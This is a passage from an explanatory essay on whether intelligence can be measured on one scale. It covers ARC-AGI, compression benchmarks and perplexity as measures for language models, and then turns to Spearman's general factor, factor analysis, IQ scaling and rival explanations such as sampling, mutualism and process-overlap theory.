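The definition also requires that everyone tested start with comparable knowledge. Chollet designed his test, now called ARC-AGI, to meet this requirement using puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on knowledge people have from early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. The organisers keep the scoring puzzles private so that developers can't train on them.

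In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. It is harder to tell from the score how *efficiently* it adapted, because OpenAI had trained it on public ARC puzzles and because the extra computing power raised the score by almost 12 points without any change in the model. The organisers released a harder set of puzzles in March 2025 and then moved to small games without instructions, where the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Counting actions fits the definition more closely. Any fixed style of puzzle will fit it less well over time, because developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles for practice, which turns a test of learning into a test of skill.

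Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to count it towards the score. The Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs by how small they can make a one-billion-byte file from Wikipedia, and it includes the program's own size in the total. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes an entry that got the file down to about 105.4 million bytes and was in second place when he submitted it in September 2026. Of these bytes, 4.3 million stored what a small language model had learned in advance. The model had to learn the rest from the file as it went along. A program that already contained all of Wikipedia would gain nothing, because the stored text would take up as much room as the file.

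### Perplexity

Compression and prediction are closely related, because a program that can predict the next word of a text needs to store only the words it gets wrong. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, language models learn from an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The average of this value over every token in the test text is the log-perplexity, or loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of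 0, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor of this kind, and that most other techniques only harness it. He proposed perplexity as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence" in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Perplexity and other measurements would set the level of the cap on intelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed a week later.

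overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
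| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The test text is code that OpenAI wrote for its own use and kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

As a measure of prediction, this is a ratio scale, unlike most tests of intelligence. But equal steps in prediction needn't be equal steps in intelligence. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another fall of 0.08 from 0.76 would reach the bottom of Pachocki's range. These numbers don't show what a model will be able to do at that loss. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody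 had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The number also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word in two, giving "choc" a probability of 25% and then "olate" a probability of 100%. Its average loss per token is half as large, though it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity look lower. Calculating the loss per character fixes this fairly easily, but deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Ivanov notes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

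### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with figures from the company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

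oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's index of overall capability, where a higher score is better.

| | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points more capable. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), that gap opened after pretraining. GPT-4.5 is a stronger counterexample to Pachocki's measure, because it predicts text better than o3 but is 12 points less capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they were almost three years apart.

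Ivanov measured the size of the effect in 19 models whose weights are public. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a similar capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as those of the best public models overall. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the differences in score. So perplexity helps predict what a language model can do, but a good prediction needs at least one more number.

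Someone who defines intelligence as prediction could accept all of this and say that o1 is no more intelligent than GPT-4o, only better at using the intelligence it has. Pachocki's talk of "harnessing" suggests a view like this. The view is consistent, but it means that a model can get much better at science and programming without becoming any more intelligent. People who worry about machines smarter than humans mostly worry about what the machines could do, and a cap on intelligence defined this way wouldn't limit that.

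### People as predictors of text

A single scale for all minds should also give sensible results for people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models. In one experiment, people read the beginning of a text from the internet and guessed the next token correctly less than a third of the time on average. In another, people judged how likely each of two possible next tokens was to be the real one, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate a human perplexity. In both experiments, people did worse than even quite small language models, including Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

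Earlier estimates rated people more favorably. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that people can compress English text to about one bit per character by using their knowledge of the topic and of the writer's argument, and they treated this as a standard for machines to reach. Tommy He's program needed about 0.84 bits per character for its Wikipedia file. The comparison is loose because the file contains a lot of repetitive formatting, which is easier to predict than prose. Even so, a program with 163 million parameters, tiny by current standards, is already near the human estimate.

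Ada had lower perplexity than the people in the experiment, but it couldn't reliably add two three-digit numbers or follow a simple argument, so lower perplexity doesn't mean greater intelligence. The comparison was also unfair to the participants, who had never practised guessing tokens, whereas Ada's training consisted almost entirely of that task. Chollet's point about skill and experience therefore applies here, as it does to every comparison of people and language models by perplexity. More practice wouldn't make the comparison fair, because no one could read as much text in a lifetime as a language model is trained on.

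## The correlations among human mental tests

Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Pachocki each decided in advance what a measure of intelligence should count. Psychologists usually start instead by giving many different tests to the same people and seeing whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. If so, scorers can disagree about which tests to include and how to weight them and still rank people in much the same order. More than a century of testing has found that people's scores on different tests are positively correlated, and this is the best evidence that intelligence has one main dimension, at least among humans.

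### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported positive correlations among mental tests in a 1904 paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He tested the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, asking each child to judge which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker and which of two weights was heavier. Their teacher ranked them by cleverness at school, and the two oldest children each ranked them by common sense outside it. Spearman calculated nine correlations, one for each pairing of a sense with a ranking. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. All nine were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

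He also studied 33 boys at an elite preparatory school, using their age-adjusted examination ranks, a pitch test and a ranking of their musical talent. The figures for pitch and music cover only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
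| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Spearman was more struck by their order, in which Classics has the highest correlation with every other measure, French generally comes next, and pitch and music come last. He inferred that each performance depends on a specific ability and on a general function common to all of them, which he later labelled g. Classics depended heavily on g, and music less so.

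Measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman invented a correction for them. For the village children, he divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, where 0.55 was the average correlation among the three rankings and 0.25 the average among the three senses. The result is about 1, and he concluded that whatever cleverness and common sense share is identical to whatever the senses share. A sample of 24 children was too small to support this conclusion, because all three averages are very uncertain, and so is any number calculated from them.

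Spearman's own data also contained an exception. Two tests of Latin and two of French had more in common within each language than a single general function could explain. He treated this as a minor qualification that applied only to very similar subjects, but it turned out to be important.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a group of people take K tests, and every pair of tests correlates at r. The statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The total variance is then K. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this total as possible, when the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable here, so they all get the same weight, 1/√K. The tests' own variances contribute 1 to the variance of this sum, and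 the correlations between them contribute (K − 1)r. The component's share of the total is therefore

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

Four tests that correlate at 0.5 give (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or 62.5%. Ten tests that correlate at 0.3 give 37%.

A principal component summarizes the scores, including some of what is peculiar to each test, whereas a latent factor is a hypothesis about what the tests share. In the simplest version, each score is the sum of a part that depends on g and a part that is specific to the test and includes luck. The test's factor loading is its correlation with g, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. If g is all that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, each loading must be √r, and g accounts for a share r of each test's variance.

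| | First principal component | Latent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests correlating at 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Ten tests correlating at 0.3 | 37% | 30% |
| Four tests with no correlation | 25% | 0% |

A component's share of the variance can mislead. In the last row, the four tests are unrelated, but the first component still accounts for a quarter of the variance because it is split among only four components.

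The product rule also explains the order in Spearman's table. A later factor analysis of his figures gives loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Multiplying the loadings for classics and music predicts a correlation of 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06, so one dimension summarizes very well how these boys differed on these measures.

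### Larger samples

Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, analysed the test scores of British adults aged 44 to 81, about 15,000 of whom had taken all four tests. Participants completed visual patterns, matched symbols to digits at speed, solved verbal and numerical puzzles, and alternated between numbers and letters in sequence. Correlations between the tests ranged in size from 0.30 to 0.41. The first component accounted for 55% of the variance in scores and the latent factor for 40%.

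Some of that 40% came from age. Older people tend to do worse on all four tests, which makes the tests correlate in a mixed-age sample even if they have little else in common. After correcting for age and sex, Cox and colleagues found that g accounted for 32%.

The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test scores, though *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the range at 40 to 60%. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) covers nearly 100 datasets from about 50,000 people, in countries such as Thailand, Uganda and Guyana. About three quarters of the datasets produced a single factor, and nearly all the others produced a few factors that correlated enough to yield one general factor. On average, the first factor explained 46% of the variance.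 In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took eleven tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*, points out that finding one factor in each dataset doesn't prove the factor is the same everywhere. Proving that would require giving the same tests to people in different countries and comparing the loadings. Familiarity with the materials can matter too. In one study Fradera mentions, Zambian children struggled with a pen-and-paper task but were skilled at modelling in clay.

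"All positive" is also a slight exaggeration. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, note that an archive of hundreds of datasets from intelligence research contains many correlations that are low, zero or negative. They suggest that test designers should treat the odd items as faulty and remove them. This is reasonable for someone who wants a reliable measure of g, but it makes the positive manifold partly a product of test design, because the remaining tests are those that correlate with one another. Such selection can't be the whole explanation, since Spearman didn't choose his school subjects for their correlations, but it is a reason to discount very tidy results from commercial tests.

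### Carroll's three levels

As psychologists tried more tests, they found more cases of Spearman's exception for similar subjects. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their g loadings predict, as do pairs of spatial puzzles. Cox and colleagues used only four tests, but they still had to add a link between the two reasoning tests before their model met their preset standard of fit. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities in place of g. He later allowed his factors to correlate, which again allowed for a general factor.

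The American psychologist John Carroll brought this work together in his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, for which he reanalysed more than 460 datasets. He arranged abilities in three levels:

- At the bottom are about 70 narrow abilities, such as spelling, memory span and the ability to rotate shapes in the mind.
- In the middle are eight broad abilities. They include fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and language), visual perception, memory and several kinds of speed.
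- At the top is g, which summarises the correlations among the broad abilities.

Raymond Cattell and John Horn had already proposed a similar set of broad abilities without a general factor above them. The combined Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory now guides the design of many intelligence tests.

In this hierarchy, a test relates to g only through a broad ability. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on crystallized intelligence, which has a loading of 0.8 on g, then vocabulary's loading on g is 0.64, and g accounts for 41% of the variance in vocabulary scores. Carroll's hierarchy supports the linear model by placing one dimension at the top, but it also limits the model, because describing how people differ takes at least eight more dimensions.

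### Whether different tests find the same g

A general factor would be of little use if every set of tests produced a different one. In 2004 the psychologist Wendy Johnson and colleagues analysed the scores of 436 adults who had taken three test batteries, designed by people with different ideas about intelligence. They extracted g from each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which emphasised perception and dexterity and contained few verbal tests. The general factors from four of the batteries correlated at 0.95 or more. The fifth battery, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, consists of four very similar pattern puzzles, and the lowest correlation between its factor and another battery's was 0.77.

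*Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) also found strong correlations, in five samples of between 83 and 200 young people. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, the choice of test battery makes little difference to how people rank on g, as long as the tests are diverse.

These near-perfect correlations are between latent factors, which are estimated by statistically removing luck and whatever is specific to each test. Actual scores correlate less strongly. If the total score on each of two batteries correlates at 0.9 with the same g, and the batteries have nothing else in common, the totals correlate at 0.81. About a third of people would then get two IQ scores more than 9 points apart.

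Even so, the agreement between batteries is the best answer that defenders of a single scale have to the problem of weights. Among people, the rival formulas that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe can give different numbers and still produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose one scorer counts the first five of ten tests triple, and another counts the last five triple. Their totals correlate at 0.60 if the tests are unrelated, but at 0.91 if every pair of tests correlates at 0.3.

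Positive correlations among mental tests make it more common for one person to outscore another on every test. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.5, which is high for a varied battery, and scores follow a bell curve. One person then outscores the other on all ten tests in 2 out of 11 randomly chosen pairs, or about 18%, compared with 1 in 512 if the tests are unrelated. In the other 82% of pairs, each person scores higher on at least one test, so ranking them overall requires deciding how much weight to give each test.

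The general factor also seems to weaken as ability rises. Spearman noticed in 1927 that tests correlated more strongly among children with intellectual disabilities than among other children. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel divided people who had taken the Wechsler intelligence tests into five groups by ability. The average correlation between subtests was about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 and about 0.4 among those above 122. At these correlations, the first component of eleven subtests would account for 73% of the variance in the lowest group and 45% in the highest.

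Part of this drop could come from sorting people by their test scores, which affects the correlations within each group. But studies that avoid sorting have also tended to find some weakening. If the weakening is real, a single score describes very able people less well than others, and very able people are the most important comparison for any claim that AI is smarter than humans.

### School and work

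The general factor is linked to outcomes outside mental tests, most strongly to schooling. Kaufman (2012) compared a general factor from tests of thinking with one from tests of school achievement, in two groups of American children, one with 4,969 members. The two factors correlated at 0.83 on average. At that correlation, if two children were chosen at random, the one with the higher general ability would also have the higher general achievement about 81% of the time.

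The link between tests of thinking and tests of school knowledge also holds over time, though a sceptic could say the tests are too alike for a link to be surprising. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues reported on more than 70,000 English children, whose g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their national examination results at 16. Much of the tests' predictive power also seems to come from g. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that the subtests of the Wechsler adult scale with higher g loadings generally predict grades better.

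General mental ability correlates much more weakly with job performance than psychologists used to believe. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51, and thousands of later publications cited them. In 2021 Rowe and colleagues still cited an estimate of 0.65. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at 0.31, or 0.23 from newer data alone.

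The dispute is about a statistical correction. Employers reject some applicants, so employees may vary less in ability than applicants do, which would make the correlation among employees misleadingly low. Researchers correct for this by comparing the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among those hired. That comparison requires studies that tested applicants before hiring, but about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them, so the spread of their scores had usually shrunk very little. Earlier researchers still applied the large correction to these studies.

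*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before any correction. Critics of the lower estimates object that making no correction when the right size is unknown is also a choice, and that it biases the result downwards. Their objection may justify a figure somewhat above 0.23, but not 0.51, which depended on applying a correction in cases where it was mostly unwarranted.

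| Correlation with job performance | How often the abler of two random people is also better at the job |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.31 | 60% |
| 0.23 | 57% |

*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reanalysed older data from 630 samples and found that general ability (g) consistently predicted supervisors' ratings, production records and results in training. But Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews (a correlation of 0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40) predict job performance better than general ability does. The low correlation between general ability and job performance means that a person's place on the general scale is a poor guide to how well they will do a particular job. It doesn't show that g is unreal, because performance at work also depends on effort, experience and the supervisor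 who rates it.

### What an IQ score is

An IQ score shows how a person ranks among people of the same age. The publisher first gives the test to a large sample of the population. A psychologist then ranks a new test-taker's result against the results of people of the same age in the sample and converts that rank into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 means the person did better than about 84% of people that age, and 130 means better than about 98%.

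Someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero. A score of 100 is just the average, and if everyone became twice as good at reasoning overnight, a publisher who tested a new sample would set the average at 100 again. Publishers also fit the scores to a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 needn't be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

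The number of people tested also limits how high an IQ scale can go. If a publisher tests 2,000 people, the best of them ranks 1 in 2,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 149. A score of 180 would mean a rank of roughly 1 in 20 million, and no publisher tests that many people. If a machine did better than every human on the test, IQ could not measure how far above the human range it was.

### What the general factor leaves out

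If a general factor, g, accounts for half the variance in test scores, a typical test has a loading of about 0.7. Two people with the same g would still differ by more than 15 points on such a test, scored on the IQ scale, about a third of the time. People can therefore be ranked on general ability and still differ greatly in what they are good at. Psychologists such as Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg argue that the usual tests leave out important abilities.

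The general factor, g, also summarises only *differences* between people. Almost every adult can recognise a face, follow a conversation and walk across a crowded room. These abilities require a great deal of intelligence in the ordinary sense, but a skill contributes nothing to g if everyone in the sample is equally good at it. If all humans were alike, there would be no g, however clever they were. We also can't infer the cause of the correlations from the correlations alone, and a single underlying ability is only one of several explanations.

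Using g to compare two groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same thing in the same way in both. Researchers can check this among people. When Cox and colleagues split their sample at about age 63, the pattern test had a loading of 0.51 in the younger half and 0.52 in the older half, and the other three tests also had similar loadings in both. This is good evidence that the tests measured the same general factor in both halves.

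People of different ages have similar brains and similar schooling, but abilities need not correlate the same way in other kinds of minds. A pocket calculator would score near the top of any human sample on arithmetic and at the bottom on vocabulary. Adding enough calculators to the sample would make the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary negative, without any change in the people.

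## Competing explanations of the general factor

Psychologists disagree about why scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively (the positive manifold). In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues distinguish two ways of interpreting a factor. When several thermometers rise and fall together, the factor that summarises them is temperature, which causes all the readings. An economic index also summarises figures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause them.

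If g is an underlying cause that tests measure, much as thermometers measure temperature, then the right way to weight test scores is the one that measures g best, and a machine could in principle have more of it than any person. If g is instead a summary of test scores, like an economic index, its value depends on which tests people choose to include.

### One common cause

Spearman came to think of g as a mental energy that the brain could direct to any task. Later candidates include how fast people process information, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) and brain size. All are related to test scores, but *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody has found a single process that correlates perfectly with g or fully accounts for the positive manifold.

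Other researchers have looked for g in a network of brain regions. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed that differences in intelligence come from differences in a network linking the parietal and frontal lobes. Researchers disagree about whether their theory supports a single cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, counts it as a claim that g is a real causal entity, while Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, count it as support for the view that g is not one, because it stresses interactions among many regions.

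The genetic evidence looks more promising for a common cause. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* (Procopio, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that inherited differences in DNA account for about half the variance in g. Many of the same DNA differences also affect more than one test. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) combined genetic data on twelve tests and found an average genetic correlation of 0.45 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean that exactly the same DNA differences mattered for both. A single genetic factor accounted for 47% of the genetic variance on average, but this ranged from 7% for reaction time to 85% for verbal and numerical puzzles.

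A single genetic factor is also only a rough description of cognitive ability. In *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function*, one factor fitted twelve UK Biobank tests poorly, while three correlated factors fitted them well. Brain size can't be the single cause of the general factor either, since *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide association data* reports a genetic correlation of only 0.21 between general ability and overall brain volume.

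We would expect shared genes under the rival accounts too, so they are weaker evidence for a common cause. Suppose a gene improves one small process in the brain, and six tests use that process. The gene will then be linked to all six tests, even if they have no general ability in common.

### Many elements and overlapping samples

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability. He imagined the mind as many independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on some of them, and any two tests are likely to share a few.

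Suppose there are 1,000 elements, all equally variable and unrelated to one another. A vocabulary test draws on a random 400 of them and a puzzle test on a random 225. On average, the two tests share 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.225 = 90 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two scores is 90. Their standard deviations are √400 = 20 and √225 = 15, so the correlation is 90/(20 × 15) = 0.3. In general, tests that sample fractions p and q of the elements correlate at

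$$r = \frac{Npq}{\sqrt{Np}\,\sqrt{Nq}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

where N is the number of elements. Since √(pq) is just √p × √q, this is Spearman's product rule again, with √p and √q as the two factor loadings. Spearman could explain the 0.96 loading of classics at his preparatory school by saying that classics depended almost entirely on g. Thomson could say that it drew on 92% of the elements, because 0.96² is 0.92. Both explanations give the same correlations, and *Measuring mental capacity* calls modern versions of the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

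Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model reduces to a restatement of Spearman's ideas, and that Thomson himself didn't offer it as a literal description of the mind. The arithmetic partly supports the first claim. Each person's total across all 1,000 elements would correlate with the vocabulary test at √0.4, which is exactly the test's loading on g, so Thomson's model does contain a quantity that behaves like g. But two people could reach the same total with quite different elements.

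The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks look nearly the same. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, although damage to widely shared elements should impair many abilities at once. It isn't certain how robust these findings are, and a sampling theorist can reply that tests that look narrow may still use many processes.

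### Abilities that help one another grow

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, which they borrowed from ecology. Good water, plants and fish might go together in a lake because each helps the others, without a single "lake quality" causing all three. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory develops good strategies more easily, and those strategies make better use of memory.

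The model describes how each ability grows:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\,x_j\,x_i}{K_i}$$

- $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, and $dx_i/dt$ is the speed at which it is growing.
- $a_i$ is its growth rate.
- $K_i$ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on the person's genes and environment.
- $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. In the basic model this is the same for everyone.

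The first term alone produces an S-shaped curve that levels off at $K_i$. The second adds the help from every other ability. Growth stops when the two terms cancel out, which happens when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

In an example with only memory and vocabulary, each ability raises the other by 0.2 times its own level. A person whose unaided limit is 3 for both abilities reaches 3.75 on both. Someone with a memory limit of 4 and a vocabulary limit of 3 reaches 4.79 on memory and 3.96 on vocabulary. The second person has a larger vocabulary only because of a better memory. If the two limits are equally variable and uncorrelated across the population, the final abilities correlate at 0.38.

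Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were unrelated. When the abilities did not affect one another, the correlations between them were close to zero. When every ability strengthened every other, with an effect of only 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The researchers got almost the same pattern when they removed these effects and made the limits correlate at 0.5, which represents the common-cause explanation. When the effects were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

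Mutualism requires abilities to help each other only weakly, which fits the finding that training one ability usually does little for others. The simulated correlations stayed positive even when some abilities hindered others. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that, under mutualism, the correlations should strengthen through childhood, whereas g seems stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise.

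### A few bottlenecks

Process overlap theory (2016) revives Thomson's idea with fewer and more specific elements. Some mental processes, such as rotating a shape, serve only one kind of task. Others, called executive processes, matter for many kinds of task because they control attention, keeping the goal in mind and suppressing distractions. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is necessary for every question on every test.

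In process-overlap theory, executive processes act as a bottleneck. The theory uses a form of item response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together from right and wrong answers. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, in this version a strength can make up for a weakness within one domain, such as spatial reasoning, but not for a weak executive process.

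In a simplified case, a person solves a puzzle only if both an executive step and a spatial step succeed, so the two chances multiply.

| Chance that the executive step succeeds | Spatial step succeeds 60% of the time | Spatial step succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 95% | 57% | 85.5% |

Better spatial skill adds 15 points for the person with weak attention but 28.5 for the person with strong attention. People with weak executive processes would therefore do badly at nearly everything, while the scores of people with strong ones would depend more on their particular talents. This could explain why test scores seem to correlate more strongly among people who score low. Kovacs and Conway (2019), who developed the theory, conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and doesn't measure an underlying general one.

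### Attempts to tell the accounts apart

Researchers can't settle the dispute just by checking which model fits a table of correlations. Riet van Bork and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, observe that any set of positive correlations will support a model with a general factor, whether or not such a factor exists. Some versions of mutualism imply exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model. *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020) reanalysed data from the Wechsler adult test and found support for a network of directly linked abilities, and the networks replicated in other samples. This counts against the factor models in the comparison, but another model with a common cause might fit equally well.

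Following people over time is more informative. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A common cause gives no particular reason to expect these links. An older idea, that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, would explain only the second. The study is good evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities. It also didn't change either one experimentally, so something like better schooling could have contributed to both links.

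Process overlap theory has had mixed results. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment in which people solved pattern puzzles while doing a second task. Their scores fell when the second task occupied executive attention, but not when it only filled their short-term memory for words or images. The theory predicts this result, but so does the view that executive attention is itself the common cause.

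Troche and colleagues ran a sharper test of the idea that g comes from several overlapping processes. If it does, different kinds of attention should each explain a separate part of g. The 228 adults in their data had taken 18 intelligence subtests and computer tasks measuring selective attention, sustained attention and the speed of simple decisions. All three measures were related to g, but they explained the same part of it. This is closer to what a common cause would produce. It isn't decisive, since they measured only two kinds of attention and other executive processes may explain separate parts of g.

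Mutualism currently has the best direct evidence for its mechanism, and a century of searching has not found a single common cause. The accounts are compatible, since tests could share processes, those processes could help one another grow, and some people could also benefit from generally healthier brains.

### Differences between people and structure within a person

Because g summarises differences between people, it needn't exist inside any one of them, as the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003. A pattern across people can even reverse within each person. For example, experienced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist usually makes more mistakes when typing faster.

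Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, looked for the general factor within individuals. They gave 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 days over six months. This let them test whether a person who did better than usual on one test on a given day also did better than usual on the others.

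The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. Speed had a loading of 0.27 on the general factor between people, but −0.06 within the average person once the researchers removed gradual changes such as improvement with practice. The pattern also varied from person to person. For almost all the tests, using the correlations between people to predict someone's daily ups and downs worked no better than guessing that person's average.

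This result doesn't rule out a common cause that stays constant within each person. A person's genes, for example, are the same every day, so they can cause differences between people without making any one person's scores rise and fall together. But the study shows that we can't infer how one person's mind works from a factor found by comparing people. There may be no part of the brain corresponding to g that engineers could copy to build an intelligent machine.

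### What each account implies for other minds

The explanations disagree most about minds that are built differently from ours.

| Explanation | A population of other minds should have a general factor if |
|---|---|
| Common cause | they differ in one thing that affects all their abilities |
| Sampling | different tasks draw on many of the same parts |
| Mutualism | their abilities helped one another to develop |
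| Process overlap | a few limited control processes hold back many kinds of task |

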